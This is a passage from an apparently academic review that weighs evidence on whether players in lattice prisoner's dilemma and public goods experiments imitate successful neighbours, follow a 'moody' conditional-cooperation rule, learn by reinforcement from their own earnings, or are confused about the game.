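Real players made the same choice as their best-earning neighbour about as often as shuffled players did. Chance alone would produce a higher matching rate than the real one 42.5% of the time in the first run and 28.2% in the second. Matches are common because most players defect in most rounds, and the best-earning neighbour is usually a defector too.

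Two other findings also suggest that players did not copy their best-earning neighbour. No player said in the questionnaire that they had done so. And when Grujić and colleagues simulated pure imitation on the same lattice, it led to almost no cooperation or almost full cooperation, never to the 20% they observed. The simulation is good evidence that the players did not all imitate the best neighbour, but some may have. The team accepts that the shuffling test does not definitely rule out imitation either.

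A rough calculation shows how much imitation the test could have missed. Suppose the best earner is a defector in 95% of neighbourhoods. A perfect imitator then defects 95% of the time and always matches the best earner. If the shuffle moved that player to a random position, their choices would still match about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Even if every choice were imitation, the match rate would be only about 10 percentage points higher in the real data than in the shuffled data. With a standard deviation of 0.14 points, the test could detect imitation if it accounted for at least about 3% of choices. If the best earner were a defector in 99% of neighbourhoods, that threshold would rise to about 14%. The Madrid result is therefore compatible with a few imitators, and with more of them if defection nearly always paid best.

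The Plön data gave a slightly different result. Grujić and colleagues reanalysed them and found that about 75% of actions matched the best earner's, slightly more than in 10,000 shufflings. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001 with fixed neighbours and p = 0.028 with changing ones). They suggest that the sample, the lattice, the number of neighbours or the payoffs may explain the disagreement with Madrid.

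Even a real difference may not come from imitation, because shuffling removes every influence that neighbours have on a player, including the influence of their actions. A student in Plön might cooperate because the neighbours did. The best earner in that neighbourhood may well be a cooperator, since a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earned €1.20, while a defector with two cooperating neighbours earned €1. The student's next action would then match the best earner's even if the student had never looked at the earnings.

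Whether this small amount of imitation was real makes little difference to network reciprocity. Grujić and colleagues simulated each of the rules fitted to Plön on lattices of 16 and of 10,000 players. Keeping neighbours fixed affected cooperation only when players imitated the best earner without any random choices. Under both the fitted Fermi rule and the moody rule, cooperation was the same whether neighbours stayed or changed, at least with the Plön payoffs. If people copied as unreliably as the Plön data suggest, clusters of cooperators would break up even on a large lattice.

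### Earnings and context move together

It is harder to tell whether earnings influenced players at all, because earnings were closely tied to how many neighbours cooperated. In Plön, a cooperator with k cooperating neighbours earned 30k cents and a defector earned 40 + 30k cents. A cooperator surrounded by defectors therefore earned nothing, the lowest possible amount, and might have switched to defection because of the low earnings or because no neighbours cooperated.

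The moody rule can produce a Fermi-like curve without anyone comparing earnings. Grujić and colleagues simulated the Plön experiment with players who cooperated with probability 0.20 + 0.35x after cooperating and 0.22 − 0.08x after defecting, where x is the fraction of neighbours who cooperated. The table applies this rule to a few typical situations, assuming that a cooperator's best-paid defecting neighbour has two cooperating neighbours and so earns 100 cents, and that a defector's best-paid cooperating neighbour has one cooperating neighbour and so earns 30 cents.

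| Player's last action | Cooperating neighbours | Player earned | Neighbour earned | Difference | Chance of switching, moody rule | Chance of switching, Fermi rule (β = 1.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defected | 3 | 130 | 30 | −100 | 16% | 23% |
| Defected | 1 | 70 | 30 | −40 | 20% | 38% |
| Cooperated | 3 | 90 | 100 | +10 | 54% | 53% |
| Cooperated | 1 | 30 | 100 | +70 | 71% | 70% |
| Cooperated | 0 | 0 | 100 | +100 | 80% | 77% |

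Switching rises steadily with the difference in earnings, although the players in this example respond only to actions. The two rules are almost impossible to tell apart for cooperators, but defectors switch less often under the moody rule. Traulsen and colleagues had found that real defectors were also more reluctant to change.

In their joint comparison of the three experiments, Grujić and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. For each site, they first plotted the chance of switching against the difference in earnings. The Fermi rule fitted the Plön data well, but the points from Madrid and Zaragoza did not have the shape it predicts. They then divided the Plön data by the number of cooperating neighbours, from none to four. Within each group, switching no longer depended on the difference in earnings. Nearly all the points lay inside the range that shuffled data would produce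 99% of the time.

This is a sensible way to test for copying, because a player's own action and number of cooperating neighbours determine the player's earnings, while the neighbours' earnings also depend on people further away. In Plön, a defector next to a cooperator had between one and four cooperating neighbours and earned between 70 cents and €1.60. If the cooperator earned 60 cents, the chance of switching to defection under the fitted Fermi rule should rise from 53% to 77% as the best-paid defector's earnings rise from 70 cents to €1.60, which is a large enough effect that it should have been visible.

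This analysis could have missed a weaker effect of neighbours' earnings. Only 1,524 decisions came from cooperators with at least one defecting neighbour. That is an average of 95 for each combination of the four contexts and four levels of the neighbour's earnings, which gives a 99% margin of error of about 13 percentage points even if the choices are independent. If earnings mattered half as much as the original fit suggested, the chance of switching to defection would rise by only 13 points across the whole range of earnings. A regression that used all the contexts at once would have had a better chance of finding such an effect. The breakdown by context also appears only for Plön, so the other two experiments provide less direct evidence.

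Grujić and colleagues added two sets of simulations. In the first, players followed the moody rule measured at each site, and for Madrid the simulation also included steady cooperators and defectors. These simulated players switched more often when a neighbour had earned more, as they would under the Fermi rule, and most experimental points were close to the simulated ones. In the second, players followed the Fermi rule fitted to Plön and did not show the moody pattern. So of the two rules, only the moody rule can explain both patterns in the data.

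That asymmetry is a good reason to prefer the moody rule if only one of the two can be right. But people could follow both, responding mainly to their neighbours' actions and a little to their neighbours' earnings. The second set of simulations is evidence against the Fermi rule as a complete description of behaviour, but it doesn't rule out this mixture.

In Plön, students' choices depended on the difference in earnings in the same way whether their neighbours stayed or changed every round, which fits copying better than reciprocity. There is no point in rewarding or punishing neighbours who have gone, but players can still learn from them which action earns more, because the payoffs stay the same. Still, the groups in Plön were so small that reciprocity made some sense even with changing neighbours. In Madrid's much larger group, players who had just cooperated responded to their neighbours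 in opposite ways in the two treatments, which copying would not explain.

The joint comparison concludes that players do not seem to take their neighbours' earnings into account. Its subtitle refers to "payoff irrelevance", which is broader than the test supports, because holding a player's action and context fixed also fixes the player's own earnings. The test therefore cannot distinguish whether players responded to their neighbours' cooperation or to the money it earned them.

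### Hiding the neighbours' earnings

All the players in the earlier lattice experiments could see what their neighbours had earned, so those experiments had no comparison group. Grujić and Lenaerts ran an experiment with one in Brussels. In five sessions, with 80 people, the screen showed each neighbour's last action and earnings. The other four sessions, with 64 people, were identical except that the screen showed only the action. Players could not work out the hidden earnings exactly, because these depended on people they could not see.

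Each session had 16 players on a 4 by 4 lattice. Grujić and Lenaerts chose the payoffs to encourage cooperation: T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, in points worth 2 cents each. Cooperating cost a player 1 point per neighbour and gave that neighbour 5, so the benefit-to-cost ratio was higher than the number of neighbours, which was four. Grujić and Lenaerts expected between 45% and 60% cooperation, based on Rand and colleagues' rule.

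Grujić and Lenaerts observed less cooperation than Rand and colleagues' rule predicts. In both treatments, cooperation started at about 50%, fell to around 30% after some ten rounds and stayed between 30% and 40%. Defecting also earned significantly more than cooperating. The Brussels results are clearer evidence against the rule than the low cooperation in Zaragoza, because in Brussels the cost of cooperating did not depend on what the neighbours did. But the benefit-to-cost ratio was only just above the rule's threshold, and 16 players leave little room for clusters of cooperators. Grujić and Lenaerts suggest that the ratio may need to exceed the number of neighbours by more.

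Seeing earnings did not significantly change how individual cooperation rates or total earnings were distributed, but it did appear to change when people switched. Grujić and Lenaerts regressed switching on the difference between a neighbour's earnings and the player's own, and let the effect vary with what the screen showed. The coefficients imply the following chances of switching.

| Neighbour's earnings compared with the player's | Earnings hidden | Earnings shown |
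|---|---|---|
| 10 points less | 24% | 18% |
| The same | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points more | 35% | 44% |
| 20 points more | 41% | 60% |

The middle column supports the joint comparison, because players who could not see their neighbours' earnings still switched more often when those earnings were higher. They cannot have been copying success they did not know about, so something else, such as the moody rule, must have produced the link. An experimenter who had run only the sessions with earnings shown could easily have mistaken the link for imitation.

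The last column supports the idea that players copied neighbours who earned more. The difference in earnings had about 2.4 times as strong an effect on the odds of switching when players could see earnings as when they could not. The moody rule alone does not predict this, because players in both treatments saw the same information about actions. In Brussels, the by-product that the joint comparison identified seems to account for roughly two fifths of the apparent response to earnings, and the display of earnings for the rest.

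The evidence is less precise than the reported significance levels suggest, however. Grujić and Lenaerts treated each of the thousands of decisions as a separate data point, but the decisions came from 144 people in nine groups, and players in a group influenced one another. If the nine groups are the units, even a perfect separation between the two treatments would arise by chance 2 times in 126, or 1.6%. The regression's p-value for the extra effect of the display is about 3 in 10 billion. One or two unusually uncooperative groups could therefore account for much more of the difference than this p-value implies.

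The same problem explains an apparent contradiction in the results. Grujić and Lenaerts found no significant difference in cooperation between the treatments when they compared individual players, but in a regression on single decisions, showing earnings had a highly significant negative effect on cooperation. The regression coefficients imply that, halfway through the game, cooperation was about 40% with earnings hidden and 33% with earnings shown. This gap of 7 percentage points would be important if it were reliable, but nine groups are too few to be sure of it.

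Grujić and Lenaerts say that seeing a large difference in earnings might provoke a stronger emotional reaction instead of a deliberate decision to copy success. A cooperator who earned nothing and sees that a defecting neighbour earned 19 points may defect out of anger. They think it less likely that people simply learned faster in one treatment, because cooperation changed in much the same way over time in both.

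### Why the two conclusions differ

In the joint comparison, Grujić and colleagues asked whether a neighbour's earnings predicted switching among players in the same context. In the Brussels experiment, Grujić and Lenaerts asked whether showing earnings changed behaviour at all. Showing earnings could have affected behaviour in Brussels even if players didn't compare exact amounts. For example, it might have made cooperators with mostly defecting neighbours more aware of how badly they were doing. Their reaction would then depend on the context, so dividing the data by context would hide it.

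The Brussels regression of switching does not include the number of cooperating neighbours, so it cannot separate copying from a reaction to that number. Applying the earlier test to the new data could separate them. If players copy, then among those in the same context who had taken the same action, higher earnings for the neighbour should make switching more likely when the screen shows earnings and make no difference when it hides them. That result would be strong evidence for copying, since any bias remaining in the method would also appear in the sessions with hidden earnings.

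An older experiment seems to contradict the Brussels experiment more directly. Kirchkamp and Nagel, in *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments*, compared neighbourhoods of different sizes and shapes and concluded that naive imitation "may be negligible". Some of their players saw what each neighbour had earned, and others saw only the average earnings of nearby cooperators and defectors. They found no difference between these two conditions, and Grujić and Lenaerts say their own result contradicts this. But Grujić and Lenaerts also point out that both groups knew which action had earned more, so both could have imitated it. Only the Brussels experiment withheld that information.

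Evidence from other games suggests that people sometimes copy those who earn more. In market experiments that Grujić and Lenaerts discuss, Apesteguia and colleagues found that players imitated competitors who had earned more, and did so more strongly when the difference was larger. In an online experiment with social dilemmas, Watson and Kendal found that contributions were more consistent with copying high earners than with copying prestigious people or the majority. Neither study used a lattice, but both make it less surprising that earnings had some influence in Brussels.

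Copying neighbours who earned more would work against cooperation on the lattices where people played. Stable clusters of cooperators did not form there, and the best-paid neighbour was usually a defector, so a player who copied higher earners would nearly always learn to defect.

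## Whether players learned from their own earnings

Players who ignored what their neighbours earned could still see their own earnings, and may have repeated whatever paid well. Such a player can look like a moody conditional cooperator. A player who cooperates among cooperators earns a good amount and cooperates again, while one who cooperates among defectors earns little or nothing and stops. A player who defects usually earns enough to keep defecting. The number of cooperating neighbours therefore predicts the player's next move, even though the player reacts only to their own earnings.

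The joint comparison of the three lattice experiments cannot rule this out, because it held players' own earnings fixed.

### How reinforcement works

The standard model of this kind of learning goes back to Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller in the 1950s. In the version that Ezaki and colleagues used, each player has a probability p of intending to cooperate and a fixed aspiration level A, the earnings above which they are satisfied. After each round, the player goes through three steps:

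1. Compare r, the average earnings per neighbour in that round, with A.
2. Turn the difference into a stimulus, s = tanh[β(r − A)]. The tanh function keeps s between −1 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the player is to money. A positive s means satisfaction and a negative s means disappointment.
3. Adjust p so that a satisfying action becomes more likely and a disappointing one less likely.

The adjustment depends on what the player did.

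| | Satisfied (s ≥ 0) | Disappointed (s < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| After cooperating | p + (1 − p)s | p + ps |
| After defecting | p − ps | p − (1 − p)s |

The neighbours' actions do not appear anywhere in these formulas. They matter only through r.

Ezaki and colleagues set T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and gave each player four neighbours. One of the combinations they simulated was β = 0.4 and A = 0.5. With these values, if a player whose p is 0.5 cooperates and three neighbours do too, r is 2.25 and s is tanh(0.4 × 1.75), or 0.60. The new p is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80. If the player cooperates but no neighbour does, r is 0, s is −0.20 and p drops to 0.40. The same calculation gives the following values for the other cases.

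| Cooperating neighbours | Earnings after cooperating | New p | Earnings after defecting | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.03 |

As more neighbours cooperate, a player becomes more likely to cooperate after having cooperated, and less likely after having defected. However, the fall after defection looks too steep compared with most of the experiments, and the lack of any difference between the two cases when no neighbour cooperates also looks wrong.

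Both problems shrink in pooled data, because people who have just cooperated usually had a higher p to begin with. If a cooperator starts at 0.8, the new p lies between 0.64 and 0.95, depending on the neighbours. If a defector starts at 0.2, it lies between 0.01 and 0.16. The gap between cooperators and defectors is therefore wide whatever the neighbours did, and the line after defection is fairly flat because p has little room to fall.

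### The pattern without the rule

Ezaki and colleagues simulated 100 such players on a 10 by 10 lattice, usually for 25 rounds. Each player started with p = 0.5 and did the opposite of what they intended 20% of the time. Cooperation fell for about 20 rounds and then levelled off, much as in the Madrid experiment. The moody pattern appeared on the lattice, on a random network and in closed groups of five, although the simulated players had no information about what others had done.

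The pattern appeared only when β was not too small and the aspiration level A was between S and P (0 and 1 with these payoffs). In that range, a cooperator surrounded by defectors is disappointed, while a defector is always satisfied. If A is below S, every outcome is satisfying and players hardly respond to the context. If A is well above P, defectors among defectors are disappointed and try cooperating. With A = 2, players in uncooperative neighbourhoods cooperated more often after defecting than after cooperating, the opposite of what people did.

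Players with an aspiration between S and P resemble those who follow grim retaliation, since they stop cooperating when others exploit them and are then content to defect. But when Ezaki and colleagues simulated a noisy version of grim retaliation, it did not produce the moody pattern, which required the gradual change in p.

This range of aspirations exists in the Plön game, where it runs from 0 to 10 cents per neighbour, but not in Madrid or Zaragoza, where S and P were both zero. An aspiration slightly above zero might still work there, because a defector among defectors would be mildly disappointed and sometimes try cooperating. That would produce a falling line after defection like the one on the Zaragoza lattice. It would also help explain why pairs in the Madrid team's later experiment, who played for the same payoffs, escaped from mutual defection. But this case differs from the one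 Ezaki and colleagues identified and would need its own simulations.

The 20% error rate also keeps cooperation from falling below 20% even if every player intends to defect. It therefore partly sets the level at which the simulations settle, although Ezaki and colleagues report similar levels with other error rates. Players who err this often would almost never defect in every round, as 33 people did in the second Madrid run. Ezaki and colleagues allowed for such people by adding players who always defect, and the learners still showed the moody pattern when these defectors made up as much as half of the population. Reinforcement could therefore account for the players who mixed cooperation and defection, but the steady defectors still have to be added by assumption.

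### Learning the rule's parameters

Cimini and Sánchez had used reinforcement differently two years earlier. Their simulated players already followed the moody rule, cooperating with probability q after defecting and px + r after cooperating, where x is the fraction of neighbours who cooperated. Each player had its own values of q, p and r, which changed with experience. They asked which kinds of change would produce a population that behaved like the people in Madrid and Zaragoza.

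A player who learns by reinforcement adjusts whichever part of the rule produced the latest action. Suppose a player with q = 0.20 defected last round and cooperates this round, as do 80% of the neighbours. With the payoffs in the simulations (T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5), the player earns 0.7 per neighbour. That is 0.2 above an aspiration of 0.5, so at a learning rate of 0.1, q rises to 0.216. If only 20% of the neighbours cooperate, the player earns −0.2 per neighbour and q falls to 0.186.

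Cimini and Sánchez compared reinforcement with five ways of copying other players' rules and with a rule that moved each player towards the best response to the neighbours. They simulated each with 1,000 players on a lattice, on a network with hubs and in a population whose connections changed every round. Only reinforcement gave results like those of the experiments. Players kept different rules, but the values in those rules gathered around the same averages whatever the network or starting values. About 30% of players cooperated in each round. Overall cooperation dropped to 25% when 20% of the population always defected and to 20% when 40% did, but the other players learned the same rules. The 40% case is close to Madrid's second run in both the share of players who always defected and the level of cooperation.

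Ezaki and colleagues object that the moody pattern is built into this model. Satisfaction and disappointment change p and r by the same formula, so the two converge to the same value. The chance of cooperating after cooperating is then r(1 + x), which rises with x unless the player has stopped cooperating altogether. The simulations could therefore end in little other than a moody pattern or permanent defection.

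The objection is sound, but it leads to a prediction that fits the data poorly. If p equals r, a player who has cooperated should be twice as likely to do so again when all the neighbours cooperated as when none did. On the Zaragoza lattice, the probability rose by only about a quarter, and in the second Madrid run it nearly tripled. Cimini and Sánchez do show that the moody rule can survive if people adjust it by their own results, whereas most forms of copying would wipe out the variety and best response would eliminate cooperation. This leaves open how people came to have the rule.

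The two models also assume different aspiration levels. Cimini and Sánchez got their best results with an aspiration between P and R, and considered a level below P "at least questionable". Ezaki and colleagues needed a level below P. Because the models reinforce different things, each could work with its own aspiration level, but they cannot both describe the same people. Deciding between them requires estimating aspiration levels from players' actual choices.

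### Students in groups of four

Horita and colleagues made such an estimate with 200 students at Hokkaido University. The students played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 rounds of a public goods game, both in groups of four. The prisoner's dilemma came first in half the sessions and second in the other half. In each round of it, a student received 25 yen and could pay 15 yen to give each of the other three students 10 yen. Everyone earned 40 yen if all four cooperated and 25 yen if nobody did, while a lone cooperator earned 10 yen. Half the students kept the same partners throughout a game, and the other half got new partners every round from a pool of 20.

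Cooperation declined in both treatments but was consistently higher with fixed partners, unlike in Plön. With fixed partners, students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate than those who had just defected. Both groups cooperated more when more of their partners had, and the increase was about the same for each. On the lattices, players who had just defected were no more likely, and sometimes less likely, to cooperate when more of their neighbors had.

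The rising line after defection is hard to explain by reinforcement learning. A defector earns more when more partners cooperate, which can only make a reinforcement learner more inclined to defect. Yet Horita and colleagues' simulations of the fitted models reproduced the students' pattern, probably because of pooling across groups. In a group where cooperation has paid well, everyone has learned to cooperate often, so even a member who defected last round has a higher p than a defector in a group where cooperation has failed.

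Horita and colleagues then compared four models of the students' choices. Two were plain conditional cooperation and a version of the moody rule in which neighbours' cooperation could affect a player's next choice whether the player had just cooperated or defected. The other two were reinforcement models, Bush–Mosteller (described above) and Roth–Erev, in which a player keeps a running score of what each action has earned and favours the action with the higher score. The table gives each model's Akaike information criterion, which penalises both poor fit and extra parameters. Lower values are better, and values can be compared only within a column.

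| | Prisoner's dilemma, fixed partners | Prisoner's dilemma, changing partners | Public goods, fixed partners | Public goods, changing partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 2,423 | 2,279 | 1,316 | 757 |
| Moody rule | 2,037 | 1,869 | 715 | −160 |
| Bush–Mosteller | 1,901 | 1,522 | 820 | −218 |
| Roth–Erev | 1,899 | 1,611 | 745 | −222 |

Plain conditional cooperation fit worst in every column. The reinforcement models fit best in three columns, and the moody rule fit best in the public goods game with fixed partners. The differences look large because they add up over 1,900 choices. In the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners, the moody rule assigned a typical probability of 0.59 to the choices students made, and the reinforcement models assigned 0.61. Tossing a coin would give 0.50. With changing partners, the figures were 0.61 for the moody rule and 0.67 for Bush–Mosteller.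 Horita and colleagues reasonably conclude only that reinforcement is about as accurate as the moody rule.

Even that may overstate the evidence for learning. The fitted aspiration level was below 10 yen, the least a student could earn, so every outcome counts as satisfying in the model. Students therefore became more likely to repeat whatever they did, and their earnings affected only how much more likely. This is closer to forming a habit than to learning by trial and error. The fitted level is also below the range that Ezaki and colleagues' theory requires, which would be 10 to 25 yen in this game, and even further from the level that Cimini and Sánchez preferred.

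The reinforcement models had another advantage. They carry a student's whole history forward in p or in the running scores, whereas the moody rule uses only the previous round. A student who has defected 15 times in a row has a very low p, but the moody rule does not distinguish that student from anyone else who has just defected. If students simply differed in how often they cooperated, a model with a longer memory would capture those differences and fit better, even if nobody had learned anything. Bush–Mosteller had its biggest advantage when partners changed, where students barely responded to one another and most of what remained to explain was their tendency to repeat their own choices. A fairer comparison would give the moody rule a personal baseline for each student.

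### What happens when partners change

When partners changed between rounds, Horita and colleagues found no link in the prisoner's dilemma between a student's cooperation and the partners' previous actions. The screen showed the last actions of the student's new group, most of whom had played the previous round with other people. Their actions had not affected the student's earnings, so a student who learned only from earnings had no reason to react to them. The result is therefore consistent with the reinforcement account, but it is equally consistent with Horita and colleagues' explanation that reciprocity has no purpose when partners do not stay.

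The Madrid control treatment is a harder test. There, the neighbours whose actions the team counted had just determined the player's earnings but were about to leave. Their leaving would not affect a reinforcement learner. Someone who had cooperated among cooperators would have earned well and would be more likely to cooperate again, just as with fixed neighbours. The Madrid conditional cooperators did the opposite. Earnings alone cannot explain this unless people learn differently when they know their neighbours will change. The Plön students behaved more as the reinforcement model predicts, since they showed the same pattern with fixed and changing neighbours.

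### Norms and imitation as additional causes

People may also care about doing what they ought to do. In *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016) derive the Zaragoza results from a model in which players balance money against social norms. In pursuing money, the simulated players learn both from what they earned and from what the other action would have earned, with older rounds gradually counting for less. Social norms pull them more strongly towards cooperation if they or their neighbours have cooperated, and especially if both have.

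The model reproduced the fall in cooperation on the Zaragoza lattice and how widely individual pupils' cooperation rates varied. Matching both is harder than matching the moody lines alone. But the model assumes the moody pattern by adding an extra pull towards cooperation when a player and the neighbours have all cooperated, so the complaint against Cimini and Sánchez applies here too. The model offers a motive for the pattern, but no lattice experiment has measured whether players had that motive.

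Realpe-Gómez and colleagues also see a difficulty in interpreting Horita and colleagues' results, because players could usually work out from their own earnings how many others had cooperated. A model that uses only earnings therefore still includes that information indirectly, and its good fit does not show that players ignored what others did.

In a more recent model, copying and learning from experience together produce the moody pattern (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025, *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration*). A simulated player sometimes copies its neighbours and sometimes tries the other action for a while, keeping it if it earns more than the old one did. Copying makes players more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours cooperated, whichever action they took last. Trial and error strengthens this effect for cooperators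 and weakens it for defectors, because a defector whose neighbours are still cooperating has no reason to stop defecting.

Hou and colleagues compare the model with experiments only in outline, and some of the findings they want to explain are doubtful. They treat the Plön students as more likely to experiment with defection than with cooperation, but the two rates were too close to tell apart. They also say that the benefit-to-cost ratio in the Plön game exceeded the number of neighbours, when it was lower. The mechanism is plausible, and the Brussels experiment gives some reason to think that people do both, but the comparison with Plön adds little support.

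### The same argument in public goods games

Public goods researchers have a similar dispute, with more data. One side thinks that players contribute because they care about others or about fairness, and cut back when others give less. The other thinks that many players do not understand at first that contributing loses them money, and learn this from their earnings. Both sides predict that contributions fall. Both also predict that people give more after others have given more, since generous partners raise a player's earnings.

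Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, tested several rules for how players change their contributions. Under the payoff-based rule, a player who raised or lowered their contribution keeps moving it in the same direction if their earnings went up, and reverses if their earnings went down. According to one of the researchers in PsyPost, this rule helped explain decisions in all three versions of the game, while a rule based on the other players' earnings did not help in any.

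Horita and colleagues tested a similar rule on their own public goods data, and it fitted worse than all four of their other models, including plain conditional cooperation. They attribute the disagreement mostly to a difference in method. The earlier analysis tested whether each rule had a statistically significant effect, while they measured how well each rule predicted players' choices. A rule can have a real effect and still predict poorly, so the two results are compatible, but together they suggest that learning by reversing direction is only a small part of what people do.

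Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested the fairness explanation more directly by having people play with computers. No other person could gain from their contributions, yet the players divided into the same types as in ordinary games, and about half still gave more when the computers gave more. Concern for other people's welfare cannot explain this, which is a serious problem for treating a table of conditional contributions, like the one the Zurich students filled in, as a direct measure of generosity.

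Later work from the same side tried to separate learning from reciprocity. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* describes an experiment that showed players either payoffs or other people's contributions, but not both. Contributions fell more among players who saw payoffs. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people moved towards the choice that earned them most even when their partners were computers playing at random. They did so in groups as large as 12, where it is hard to pick out one's own contribution from everyone else's. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, which compares 237 published games, also supports the view that players are confused and learn.

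These experiments show that people can learn from their earnings in such games, but not that learning is the only cause of the decline. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline mainly to people who give more when others do but prefer to give slightly less than them. Contributions can then fall even without free riders. If all four members of a group give 90% of what the others gave on average in the previous round, contributions of 10 tokens fall to 3.5 after ten rounds.

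Fischbacher and Gächter also regard the restart effect, the recovery of cooperation when a game begins again, as evidence against pure learning. But the University of Trento's *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, a summary of a talk, argues that self-interested players with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs can also produce the effect. A player who wrongly thinks contributing could become profitable after a restart would try it again. On a lattice with fixed neighbours, the same belief may be correct, because conditional cooperators respond to cooperation.

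*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports an experiment that tested for confusion by telling some players which strategy would earn them the most and which would earn the group the most. This information had no significant effect on their conditional contributions, on what they gave in a repeated game or on what they expected from others. If players had contributed mainly because they didn't know which strategy would earn them the most, the information should have noticeably reduced contributions.

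### Recent work on confusion

Wang, Li and Wang (2024) reopened the argument in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They repeated the comparison between human and computer partners, but required players to answer a quiz about the game correctly before starting. Players contributed more with humans than with computers, and the mix of player types differed significantly between the two conditions. By the researchers' measure, only 2.5% to 4% of players misunderstood the game.

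The replies concentrated on that measure. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that in one of the two experiments, 74% of players failed a question that Burton-Chellew and his co-authors had used in 2016, which asked whether the contribution that earns a player most in a single round depends on what the others contribute. It does not, because each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player, whatever the others do. Wang and colleagues had asked how much a player should contribute to maximise earnings if the others gave a total of 30. Someone can answer that correctly and still believe that their contribution will influence what others give in the same round.

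Strømland and colleagues add that the 72 players in that experiment were too few to show whether confusion affected a player's type. A study of 2,042 people found that about 40% misunderstood the game and that their types differed from those of people who understood it. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues could not show that their longer quiz reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group that took an ordinary, shorter one. Fosgaard and Wengström also note that people in the experiment still contributed a good deal to computers.

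Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al*, argue that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation, and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* defends a similar position. This is good advice for designing experiments, but it does not establish how much confusion there was in past ones. The main difficulty for explanations based on social preferences is that players also contribute to computers, while the main difficulty for explanations based on confusion is that they contribute more to humans, since a player who misunderstands the payoffs should misunderstand them equally in both cases.

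In the largest recent analysis, *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) examined 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games. They do not choose between confusion and social preferences as explanations, and they say researchers have reached no consensus on the two. They grouped players by the pattern of their contributions over time, then fitted a model in which each player has a hidden intention to cooperate or defect that can change from one round to the next. About 21% were "Switchers", who changed intention often. Earlier classifications had mostly put these players in categories such as "confused" or "other".

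Hausladen and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement models fail to capture these players' behavior because such models describe gradual adjustment rather than sudden reversals. A hidden intention that lasts for a while and then flips would also be a more literal "mood" than a player's last action. But random choices also produce frequent reversals, so naming the pattern does not show that an intention causes it.

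The lattice experiments never tested for confusion in this way. A simple test would put one person among eight simulated neighbours who follow the fitted moody rule, and tell the person that no one else is playing. If the person still produced the moody pattern, then the pattern would not require fairness or concern for the neighbours. Suri and Watts's experiment used computer players, but it was not such a test because participants thought those players were human.

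### How constant learning can look like no learning

Sánchez co-wrote the 2012 statement that the Madrid experiment had shown no learning. Two years later, Cimini and Sánchez concluded that "the observed behaviors arise mostly from learning". Both statements can be true, because players can learn in every round while the population's average behaviour stays the same.

Suppose a player in Ezaki and colleagues' model (β = 0.4, A = 0.5, errors in 20% of choices) has one cooperating neighbour out of four in every round, and the player's intended probability of cooperating, p, has fallen to about 5%. With errors, the player actually cooperates 23% of the time. Each cooperation earns 0.75, which is mildly satisfying, and raises p by about 9.4 percentage points. Each defection earns 2 and lowers p by about 2.8 points. Cooperation is rarer but has the larger effect, so the average rise (0.23 × 9.4)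 and the average fall (0.77 × 2.8) are both about 2.2 points a round and cancel out.

This player learns in every round, but the changes cancel out on average. From this starting point, the chance of cooperating next is 29% after cooperating and 21% after defecting. These chances would be the same in round 30 as in round 50, so comparing the two periods would show a stable rule with a moody gap. Theorists call this state a self-correcting equilibrium, and Cimini and Sánchez suggest that the level of cooperation in the experiments is such an equilibrium.

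Whether to call this learning depends on whether the player's rule is the current probability of cooperating, which changes constantly, or the formula for updating that probability, which never changes. *Predicting human cooperation* has the same ambiguity in its model of the Madrid data. The model lets players' caution, bias and drift change from round to round in response to what happened to them, but the equations that govern those changes stay fixed. Without sorting players into types, it closely predicted the spread of final earnings, even for data it had not been fitted to. The session that the Madrid team described with a nearly constant rule can therefore also be described with constantly changing parameters.

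The comparison of early and late rounds in Madrid has some value as a test of reinforcement learning, since it should detect learning before the balance is reached. Reaching that balance took about 20 rounds in Ezaki and colleagues' simulations, and the first block in the Madrid comparison also covered 20 rounds. The Madrid team found one modest change in the first run and none in the second. The result would be the same whether players did most of their adjusting early in the session or hardly adjusted at all.

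A better way to tell the two accounts apart is to test whether rounds before the last one affect what a player does. Under the moody rule only the last round matters, whereas under reinforcement older rounds still affect p, and each new round removes a share of their effect equal to the size of the stimulus. In the example above, 46% of the effect of an earlier action would remain after a defection and 90% after a cooperation. If players learn this way, their action from two rounds ago should help predict the next one. The Madrid team tested this in their small-group experiment, allowing for personal baselines, and found that the earlier action made no significant difference. This is evidence against slow reinforcement in those groups, but not against a fast version in which strong reactions remove the effect of earlier rounds almost immediately.

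An experiment could also break the link between earnings and context by adding a random bonus or deduction to each player's earnings after every round, without changing the payoffs of the game or hiding what the neighbours did. Players who repeat whatever paid well would cooperate more after cooperating and getting a bonus, and less after cooperating and getting a deduction, while players who respond to their neighbours would ignore these adjustments.
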